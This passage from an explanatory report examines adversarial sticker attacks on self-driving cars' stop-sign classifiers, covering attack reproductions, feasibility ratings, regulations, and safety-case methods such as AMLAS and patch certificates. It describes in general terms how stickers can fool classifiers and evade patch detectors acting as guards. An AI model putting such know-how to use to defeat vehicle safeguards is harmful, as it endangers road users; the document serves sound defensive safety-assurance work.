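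The attack's success rate fell much more in further digital tests. In a series that started at 70%, brightening the image reduced the rate to 35% and changing the perspective reduced it to 23%. When the researchers combined changes to the patch's angle and colour with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective, the rate was between 7% and 18%.

They then printed patches on ordinary office paper and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had fairly little effect on the attack, but a small change in camera angle could make it fail. They gave no success rate for these tests. Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that, despite their expertise in AI and cybersecurity, they could not find a reliable way to produce robust printed patches in the limited time they had. They think attacks under real road conditions would require significant resources and knowledge.

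This evidence is useful because most studies of attacks are by the attacks' inventors, who know the unpublished details. But it shows only how hard one method was for one small team in 2023. It also counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave one chosen wrong label, which Eykholt and colleagues had found harder to achieve than any wrong label. Results varied widely between pairs of true and wrong labels, so an attacker who chooses an easy pair can do better than the averages.

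Hamon and Junklewitz also object that a random alteration to the sign might have a similar effect to an elaborate sticker. That makes an attack with GRAPHITE less likely, since a sensible attacker would take the easier route. But the junction is no safer, so a manufacturer that lowers its rating for adversarial stickers for this reason still has to deal with paint, dirt and plain tape.

### Rating the stop-sign sticker

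The next table rates the sticker from the stop-sign example on the five factors, for an attacker who designs a new pattern and for one who copies a working pattern. The ratings are illustrative. A real assessment would use the manufacturer's own tests and its chosen scale under ISO/SAE 21434.

| Factor | Designing a new sticker | Copying a sticker that works |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Less than a day |
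| Expertise | Machine learning, programming and printing | Almost none |
| Knowledge of the target | Public models may be enough, but details of the car's model help | Which car the sticker works on |
| Opportunity | Easy access to signs, plus a car for testing | A few minutes beside an unguarded sign |
| Equipment | Graphics cards, a camera and a printer | A printer |
| **Feasibility** | **Low to medium** | **High** |

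The difficulty Hamon and Junklewitz had belongs in the first column. That difficulty protects cars only until someone publishes or sells a working design. The first column can also overstate the difficulty, since Wang and colleagues fooled one commercial car with patterns they designed using public detectors.

A manufacturer needs to rate the easiest existing attack route and update the rating when an easier one appears. Regulation 155 requires processes for keeping the risk assessment current, so a published sticker attack that works on a manufacturer's car should trigger a new assessment even if the car has not changed.

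Test results for a defence can affect this rating. If a patch detector catches every known sticker, the attacker has to design a new one and moves from the second column to the first. If the new design also has to get past the detector, it takes more time and expertise. The gain may be temporary, because the first person to succeed can share the design file. A certificate makes the attacker's time and equipment irrelevant, but only for the images it covers and for patches up to the assumed size.

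Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a separate scale for how close the published evidence for an attack comes to a real road:

- Level I: someone has shown the weakness in the same type of AI on a task unrelated to vehicles.
- Level II: someone has shown it on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
- Level III: someone has shown it on a vehicle or a similar test platform.
- Level IV: someone has reported it in a vehicle on the road.

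The GRAPHITE reproduction is at level II, and the drives by Wang and colleagues are at level III. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list real-world failures of vision systems, which were probably accidents, not attacks. This may mean that attackers have little interest in stickers, but police reports and crash records might not reveal a sticker attack.

### A trial audit of a sign classifier

An auditor has no pass mark to apply and so has to write one. Alagarswamy and colleagues drew up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, based on existing standards, and tried three of them on a classifier for 43 types of German road sign. They assumed that sign recognition that helped to control the car's speed would be rated level A, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262.

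| Requirement | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | Fail, 79% |
| The same requirement | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack | Fail, 21% |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of the data and training code | Pass |
| Someone can explain the model's decisions | Heatmaps for 60 images of each type of sign | Pass |

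The team chose the 90% limit only as an example and left it to experts in the field to justify a real one. The heavy-rain result would have passed with a limit of 75%. The requirement applies at all four risk levels but does not specify which worst case to test, so a developer could pass by testing rain without ever testing an attack.

The 21% is also weak evidence about stickers. The attack was purely digital and changed pixels across the whole image by up to 0.3, which would be clearly visible if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Alagarswamy and colleagues state that physical attacks are a larger threat and more important to test.

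The explanation test was much easier to pass. The heatmaps showed that the classifier relied mostly on the centre of each image, where the sign is, and the team accepted this as the intended behaviour. A classifier that a sticker would easily fool could pass the same test, because heatmaps of clean signs don't show what the classifier does when a sticker covers part of the sign. The audit also covered only the classifier, on the assumption that a separate detector had already found the sign.

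Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend checking the model's design, its robustness within the larger system and the soundness of its defences. They want a trusted independent auditor to have full access to the model, since an audit has to consider the strongest attacker. They also recommend testing both attacks that aim for one chosen label and attacks that aim for any wrong label. But they find no scientific consensus on how much tests of vehicles should let an attacker change an image, so two competent auditors could test different patches on the same car and reach opposite conclusions.

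### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

New rules for self-driving cars give more weight to the manufacturer's safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (June 2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, but the regulation for countries that use type approval still had to pass through a legal waiting period.

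The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft of this regulation, number 185, on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries party to the underlying agreement object within six months. It enters into force on the day it is adopted, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027.

In meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules are therefore unlikely to supply the missing numerical threshold for sticker attacks.

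A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the general standard as a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, and no method counts as better than the others.

A careful driver would normally recognise a stop sign with stickers covering 2% of its picture, so a car that drives past it does worse than a human in that situation. The manufacturer might answer that its car is safer overall because it never gets tired or distracted. Whether an authority accepts this depends on whether it compares single situations or total harm, and an attacker can keep creating the one situation in which the car does worse. Further guidance was still in draft in 2026, with revisions due at a meeting in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and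 Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The European Union regulates fully automated vehicles through Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers to supply documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. A safety argument about stickers on signs falls under this requirement if the manufacturer and the authority agree that an altered sign is a relevant scenario.

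### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the law that addresses adversarial examples most directly, but it hardly applies to cars. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It does not define "appropriate" numerically.

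Under Article 2 of the Act, most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to high-risk AI systems in products covered by certain older EU laws, including the type-approval rules for motor vehicles. The European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules about AI systems that are safety components. An approval authority therefore can't refuse to approve a car only because its sign classifier does not meet Article 15.

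It is less clear which parts of a car count as safety components. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which seems to cover a classifier that reads stop signs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who examined the 2021 proposal, point out that EU machinery law uses the term only for parts that a product can function without. In a self-driving car, almost every part that matters for safety is also needed for driving, so they call for a clear definition of which AI systems the term covers.

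Article 15 will not yet bind other high-risk systems in December 2026 either. An amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For a car's sign classifier, the more important date is when the Commission adopts vehicle rules that carry over the requirement on adversarial examples. Until then, the manufacturer's main legal duty in the EU to consider stickers comes from the general wording of Regulation 155 and the rules on automated driving.

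## Putting the evidence into a safety argument

A manufacturer's safety argument has to show why its sticker tests support a claim about the car. Engineers can start from published methods for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, but these mostly deal with accidental errors, such as a sign hidden by fog. An argument about stickers also has to cover deliberate attacks.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

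Engineers have used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, in healthcare, aerospace and driving. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using stop-sign detection as an example. For each of the six AMLAS stages, the developer completes a ready-made piece of argument with its own documents. Together, these pieces form the safety case for the component.

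The example leaves out deliberate attacks, so the last column of the table extends the method to stickers.

| Stage | What the developer produces | Where evidence about stickers enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it has to meet | The threat model |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | The size, shape and number of stickers to withstand |
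| 3. Data | Separate images for development, internal tests and verification, with a log of their origin | Patched training images and the attack that produced them |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Settings for adversarial training and early robust accuracy |
| 5. Verification | Tests and proofs on images the developers have not used | Adaptive attacks and certified accuracy |
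| 6. Deployment | Tests on the vehicle's own computer, and monitoring in use | Alarm delays, printed stickers and fallback tests |

In stage 1, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1% per frame. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how easily a requirement can miss its purpose. At 20 frames a second, a 1% rate means a false stop sign in 720 frames an hour. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in 20 throughout the approach and still reach 95%. An attacker needs only one such sign, so a requirement about stickers has to apply to each sign separately.

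Stage 2 turns these needs into targets for the model. In the example, the detector's mean average precision must stay at or above 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obscuration vary. The obscuration levels go up to 50%, so a sticker covering 2% of the image may seem to be included. But leaves and dirt, like the small plain squares that D'Urso and colleagues tested, do not reveal how the model handles a pattern designed to fool it. Stickers therefore need a requirement of their own, such as: *with any allowed sticker on a stop sign, at least three of the five readings before the braking point are "stop".*

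The training records enter the argument in stages 3 and 4. They matter because two classifiers with the same robust accuracy may deserve different levels of trust. If the data log shows that every training patch started from random noise, an assessor knows to test patches that started from photographs. The development log should also include rejected versions, because a team that trains 50 versions and keeps the one with the best internal result will probably see a lower result on new images.

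For stage 5, Paterson and colleagues want testers to choose verification images with "an adversarial mindset" and to over-represent difficult cases. Verification also has to be independent of development. Testers running adaptive attacks still need full access to the model, but the developers must not train on the testers' stickers and then count the same test as passed.

Proofs also belong in stage 5. The York example uses the tool DeepCert to prove that fog up to a certain density cannot make the classifier mislabel any image in the verification set. According to Paterson and colleagues, methods for proving robustness to small changes do not yet scale to many industrial networks. Mask-based patch certificates largely avoid this problem because they need only the classifier's predictions. AMLAS also requires the developer to justify that the proven property captures the requirement's intent.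 For a patch certificate, this means showing that a real sticker, with its rotation and blur, stays inside the square assumed in the proof.

Stage 6 can invalidate a certificate from stage 5. The vehicle's computer may store the network's weights at lower precision, which slightly changes the predictions. Changing one label among the 666 masked predictions is enough to invalidate a PatchCleanser certificate. The developer must therefore certify the version that runs in the car.

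### From a measurement to a performance claim

A completed AMLAS argument can still contain weak evidence. In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined how a test result can support a claim about performance. Let M be the model, i an input, A the assumptions about the input and G the guarantee that the output must meet. The claim is

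P( G(i, M(i)) holds, given that i meets A ) > required performance.

A measurement E on a sample s supports this claim only if there is reason to believe that

E(s) > target ⇒ the claim is true.

To justify this step, the developer needs to show that the sample can reveal the relevant faults and represents the inputs the car will meet. The developer also needs to show that the measurement correlates with the required performance and that the result holds for inputs outside the sample.

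The team demonstrated the problem on a pedestrian detector, where it found ten outputs inside the network that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. These outputs were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians in ordinary photographs, but for only 5% to 25% after the team masked the lower half. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on the lower body. A sticker can exploit a similar dependence on one part of a sign.

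Burton and colleagues also assessed a method that proves robustness to small changes in selected images. They accepted the proof for those images but found no clear way to extend it to all inputs, or to relate the size of the changes to performance on the road.

The same questions apply to the certified accuracy of 60.0% that Saxena and colleagues reported. The proof covers every pattern within the assumed patch size, so it is very good at revealing faults. But it does not show that the German photographs represent the car's camera images, or that the percentage holds over a car's whole approach to a sign or for other signs.

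### SMIRK and deliberate attacks

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example. It applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that uses a YOLO detector and runs in a simulator. The team published the software and its safety case, which rests on 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The safety case was large even though the team deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal.

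The evidence covers the simulated car's braking as well as the detector, because tests of the model alone miss many safety violations. SMIRK also checks at runtime for inputs that differ from its training data. The team learned that simulated images limit the value of negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. A low false-alarm rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on a real street. The team also found that the formula for choosing between trained models involves important trade-offs, so everyone on the project has to agree on it. For a patch defence, one trade-off is how much clean accuracy to give up.

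Borg and colleagues do not discuss deliberate attacks, noting that ISO 21448, the standard they follow, explicitly excludes them. SMIRK's safety case is therefore complete for accidental errors but does not cover a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, even though this could cause the accident the system is meant to prevent. The check for unfamiliar inputs might flag the T-shirt, but the check is not evidence of protection until someone tests it against a pattern designed to pass it.

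### Defeaters and guards

Argument templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) can be used to record such gaps. The team wrote them at the British company Adelard for autonomous systems with machine-learning components. The templates show each defeater in the argument alongside the evidence used to answer it.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. If a printed sticker makes the car drive through a junction, the developer has to change the car or narrow the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. If testers stopped searching for such stickers after 20 steps, the remedy is to run a longer search.

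The templates again leave deliberate attacks mostly out of scope. They list a missing or unsuitable adversarial threat model as a defeater but provide no answer to it. They do mention that an attacker could design inputs that push the system into a degraded mode, as a sticker that makes the vehicle stop would.

The templates also describe guards that monitor a machine-learning component. Guards can check the component's surroundings, internal state or behaviour, and trigger a recovery action such as slowing down. A patch detector is a guard, but Bloomfield and colleagues leave machine learning out of the guards in their example because a guard has to be more trustworthy than the component it monitors. Patch detectors such as NAPGuard are themselves neural networks, so they need their own safety argument.

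A guard should also fail for different reasons than the component it guards. The templates suggest giving it different input data and a separate computer. A check against the map uses different input data, unlike a patch detector that reads the same camera image as the classifier.

The earlier TIGARS project, which included the golf-cart tests, applied hazard analysis to attacks as well as accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that attackers would be skilled and have expert knowledge of the vehicle, since anyone can buy a car and practise on it. They also treated an unnecessary emergency stop as a hazard, particularly in the middle of a junction.

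### The stop-sign argument in full

The claim "a sticker does not cause the car to run a stop sign" needs more precise wording. To show that the sticker is the cause, testers have to compare approaches to the same sign with and without it. The argument also needs a limit for each sign, because an attacker can choose the sign. In this version, the 1-point limit is illustrative:

- **Claim 0:** At every stop sign in the operational design domain, an allowed sticker adds at most 1 percentage point to the probability that the car runs the sign.
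  - **Claim 1:** The threat model includes the stickers that a capable attacker would use. *Evidence:* a review of published attacks, the feasibility rating and measurements of stickers in camera images.
  - **Claim 2:** At each sign, at least one of the following makes the car stop in time.
    - **Claim 2.1:** The car reads the sign correctly.
      - The detector finds the sign, and the sticker does not change the crop. *Evidence:* camera tests with stickers.
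      - At least three of the five readings before the braking point are "stop". *Evidence:* certificates, and adaptive attacks where there are none.
      - The tracker and label memory keep the correct label. *Evidence:* tests on continuous video.
    - **Claim 2.2:** The map contains the sign, and the car stops there even if the camera disagrees. *Evidence:* a survey of the map and its update delays.
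    - **Claim 2.3:** The patch detector raises an alarm in time, and the car then stops safely. *Evidence:* attacks on the classifier and detector together, and braking tests.
  - **Claim 3:** The complete car behaves as the tests of its parts predict. *Evidence:* drives on a test track at normal speeds with the most harmful stickers found.
  - **Claim 4:** The evidence applies to the software and roads now in use. *Evidence:* version records and monitoring.

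A car that stopped at every lamp post would satisfy Claim 0. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that false alarms and provoked stops do not create an unreasonable risk.

To see how the evidence combines, suppose the operational design domain contains 1,000 stop signs, and the developer has clean video of an approach to each (all figures here are illustrative):

1. At 600 signs, at least three of the five readings before the braking point have certificates.
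2. At 50 of these signs, test stickers change the box that the detector draws. The certificates no longer apply there, which leaves 550 signs with usable certificates.
3. Testers attack the other 450 signs with stickers designed to fool the classifier and evade the patch detector. They succeed at 30.
4. The map contains 28 of those 30 signs, so the car stops at them anyway.

At the two remaining signs, the car fails to stop because of an allowed sticker. These are only 0.2% of all signs, but they refute Claim 0, which covers every sign. The developer could add the two signs to the map, improve the classifier or exclude those junctions from the operational design domain.

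After that repair, the evidence still varies between signs. At 550 signs, a proof covers the classifier, but only tests support the claim that the crop stays the same. At 420, the developer knows only that the testers found no sticker that works. At the other 30, or 28 if the developer excluded the two junctions, the argument relies on the map. The developer should record these groups separately, because a better attack on the classifier could succeed at any of the 420 signs, but at the 550 it would have to change the crop or exceed the threat model.

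### Claims, assumptions and defeaters

Each method can support only part of the argument. The table lists the strongest defeater for each and the evidence that would answer it.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption | Strongest defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after adversarial training | The classifier reads "stop" under the kinds of sticker in the test | Real stickers resemble those in the test | A longer or different search finds a sticker that works | Attacks by an independent team, with types of sticker left out of training |
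| Patch detection | The car gets a warning in time when a sticker changes the label | Harmful stickers have features that the detector recognises | One sticker fools the classifier and avoids the alarm | A joint attack at the alarm threshold used in the car |
| Patch removal | The classifier can read the repaired sign | The program finds the sticker and leaves enough of the sign | The program misses the sticker or erases the lettering | Separate results for missed stickers and damaged signs, under adaptive attack |
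| Certificates | No allowed sticker changes the label on the certified images | The sticker fits the assumed size and shape, and the rest of the crop stays the same | The sticker changes the crop or touches too many pixels | Camera measurements, crop tests and certified approaches on video |
| Vehicle tests | The car stops despite the stickers in the test | The tests include the worst allowed sticker and conditions | An untested sticker works at another speed or junction | A search for the worst case, then new drives under those conditions |

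Attack results show whether adversarial training worked. The training itself is part of the development record and does not support the claim by itself. A detection rate supports Claim 2.3 only if the car can still stop after the alarm. An alarm 0.2 seconds before the stop line may count as a successful detection, but it cannot prevent the car from running the stop sign.

Patch removal needs particular care because it changes the classifier's input. Tests and certificates for the classifier alone do not cover its use on repaired images, so the developer has to attack or certify the remover and classifier as one system.

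### The error of multiplying defences

Suppose 40% of stop-sign images have no certificate, and the patch detector misses 10% of the attacks in its test. Multiplying these figures to conclude that only 4% of images are at risk is correct only if the detector misses the same share of attacks on uncertified images as on certified ones.

Let u be the share of uncertified images and m the detector's miss rate on those images alone. The share of images on which both defences can fail is u × m. The table shows the possible results for 100 images.

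| Situation | Uncertified images on which the detector misses the attack | Miss rate m | Images at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent of certificates | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% |
| All 10 misses fall on uncertified images | 10 of 40 | 25% | 10% |
| A new sticker evades the detector on every uncertified image | 40 of 40 | 100% | 40% |

The 10% result is the largest possible overlap for the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker is not limited to those attacks, so the figure can reach 40%. It can't go higher within the threat model, because no allowed sticker can change the label on a certified image. The real figure may be lower, since some uncertified images may resist every sticker. But an attacker can choose a sign on which both defences fail, and the car is then unprotected regardless of how well each defence performs on average.

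Some overlap in failures is likely even without an adaptive attacker. A small or blurred sign may be hard to certify, and a sticker on it may also be hard to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same pattern in ordinary software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In the experiments they cite, adding a second program typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer. If each program fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million uses. With only a 10- to 100-fold improvement, they will fail together once in 100,000 to one million uses.

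More sensors do not necessarily solve the problem, because the same sticker might fool all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, would reach 0.991 by majority vote. They add that the developer needs evidence that the sensors' errors are independent, or at least a limit on how strongly the errors depend on each other.

Testers can measure m directly by attacking the uncertified images with stickers designed to defeat both defences at once. The safety argument should use this measurement instead of the product. Similarly, if a fallback works in 95% of ordinary tests, the developer cannot multiply the remaining risk by 0.05, because the attacker may choose a junction where the fallback also fails.

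### Probability or case-by-case argument

It is not settled whether engineers can assign a probability to adversarial robustness or have to argue for it case by case, and published methods support both approaches.

Burton and colleagues express performance as a probability under stated assumptions. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a cautious belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. Paterson and colleagues describe a template by Dong and others for deriving probabilities of machine-learning failures from an analysis of hazards and their causes. A probability lets engineers compare a sticker attack with other risks and decide which to reduce first.

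In their TIGARS recommendations, Bloomfield and colleagues reject pointwise robustness (stability around individual images) as evidence that a whole system is robust. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and others, who argue that accuracy figures alone cannot establish safety. Both objections count against treating robust accuracy as the probability that the car is safe, though they do not rule out every use of probability.

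The main difficulty is the attacker's choice. If q(a) is the probability that an attacker uses sticker a, and f(a) is the probability that the car then fails, the overall probability of failure in an attack is

Σ q(a) · f(a), summed over all allowed stickers.

Testers can estimate f(a) for one printed sticker by driving towards it many times, but they have no comparable way to estimate q(a), which changes as attackers learn which stickers work. If attackers know the most harmful sticker and always use it, the sum equals the largest f(a), and testers may never have found that sticker.

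One could try to estimate the probability that such a sticker exists. Suppose ten teams search for one, and each has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. If their searches were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 0.1%. But teams that read the same papers and use the same software can easily miss the same sticker. Tramèr and colleagues weakened 13 defences, which also counts against a low estimate. However, they chose which defences to attack, so their results do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

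Probabilities are most defensible where testers can repeat the same trial, such as measuring how often the car stops for one sticker at one junction. The possibility of a more effective sticker should remain in the argument as a defeater, supported by the search records and the feasibility rating. If someone needs a single figure for the overall risk, the developer can calculate it for several assumed attack rates and present the results as scenarios.

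### Changes to the model, the attacks or the roads

A safety argument can become invalid even if its text stays the same. The next table shows what a developer has to redo after the most important changes.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Work to repeat | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights or numerical precision | Certificates and attack results for the old model | Certification, adaptive attacks, tests on the car's computer and a sample of drives | Threat model, map survey and braking tests |
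| New attack within the threat model | Conclusions from earlier searches | Attacks on uncertified signs and the patch detector, and the feasibility rating | Certificates |
| New attack outside the threat model, such as two stickers | Claim 1 and results limited to one sticker | Threat model, certification and attacks | Map survey and braking tests |
| New roads, weather or speeds | Claims about accuracy, false alarms and stopping in the new conditions | Video recordings, certification, attacks, false-alarm tests and braking tests | Results for the old conditions |

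Higher average accuracy after a model update can hide new errors. In a TIGARS experiment on detecting malicious network traffic, retraining raised accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But the new model misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that the old one had classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues call these errors regression faults. Based on the published accuracies, retraining corrected about 3,000 errors, and almost half of the remaining errors were new. The data were not images, but retraining changes an image classifier's weights in the same way.

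In the stop-sign example, an update could raise the number of signs with enough certified readings from 600 to 650 while 20 signs lose their protection, so the developer has to compare the old and new results sign by sign. The developer should also retest old stickers, but passing is not enough, because the new model may be vulnerable to different ones.

Certification is much easier to repeat than adaptive attacks, which need skilled people. With 1,000 signs, five readings per sign and 666 predictions per reading, certification takes 3.33 million predictions, which a computer can run without supervision. A developer that updates its model every month may struggle to repeat the adaptive attacks each time, and should allow for this work when it plans the updates.

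An update also takes time to reach every car. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest installing changes on a limited number of vehicles first, while checking that different versions can operate safely side by side. They point out that delaying an update also carries a risk. If a sticker that fools the classifier is already public, the developer has to weigh the errors a hurried update might introduce against the danger of keeping the old model in use. Meanwhile, the developer can restrict the operational design domain or make the cars approach affected junctions more slowly.

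A published attack may require new tests even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. The TIGARS recommendations call for a review of the hazard analysis at regular intervals, after an update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats appears. The developer should first check whether the attack fits the threat model. If it does, the existing certificates remain valid, but the developer has to recheck any result of "no sticker found" at an uncertified sign against the new method. If the attack uses two stickers, even the certified signs need new proofs.

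New roads can weaken the safety argument even without an attacker. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images from Germany for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom, where some signs are different. A certificate that depends on German images does not show how the classifier will classify a British sign. Rain can lower clean accuracy and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so the car has to recognise signs earlier even though its classifier is less accurate.

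Monitoring can reveal such changes between formal reviews. Paterson and colleagues distinguish checks made while the component is running from later reviews of whether its requirements are still suitable. The car can record each time the map and the classifier disagree about a stop sign. A cluster of disagreements at one junction could mean a sticker, a damaged sign or an outdated map, so someone has to inspect the sign. If the car misreads a sign that is missing from the map, it may record no disagreement, and the developer may learn of the error only from a safety driver or a crash report.
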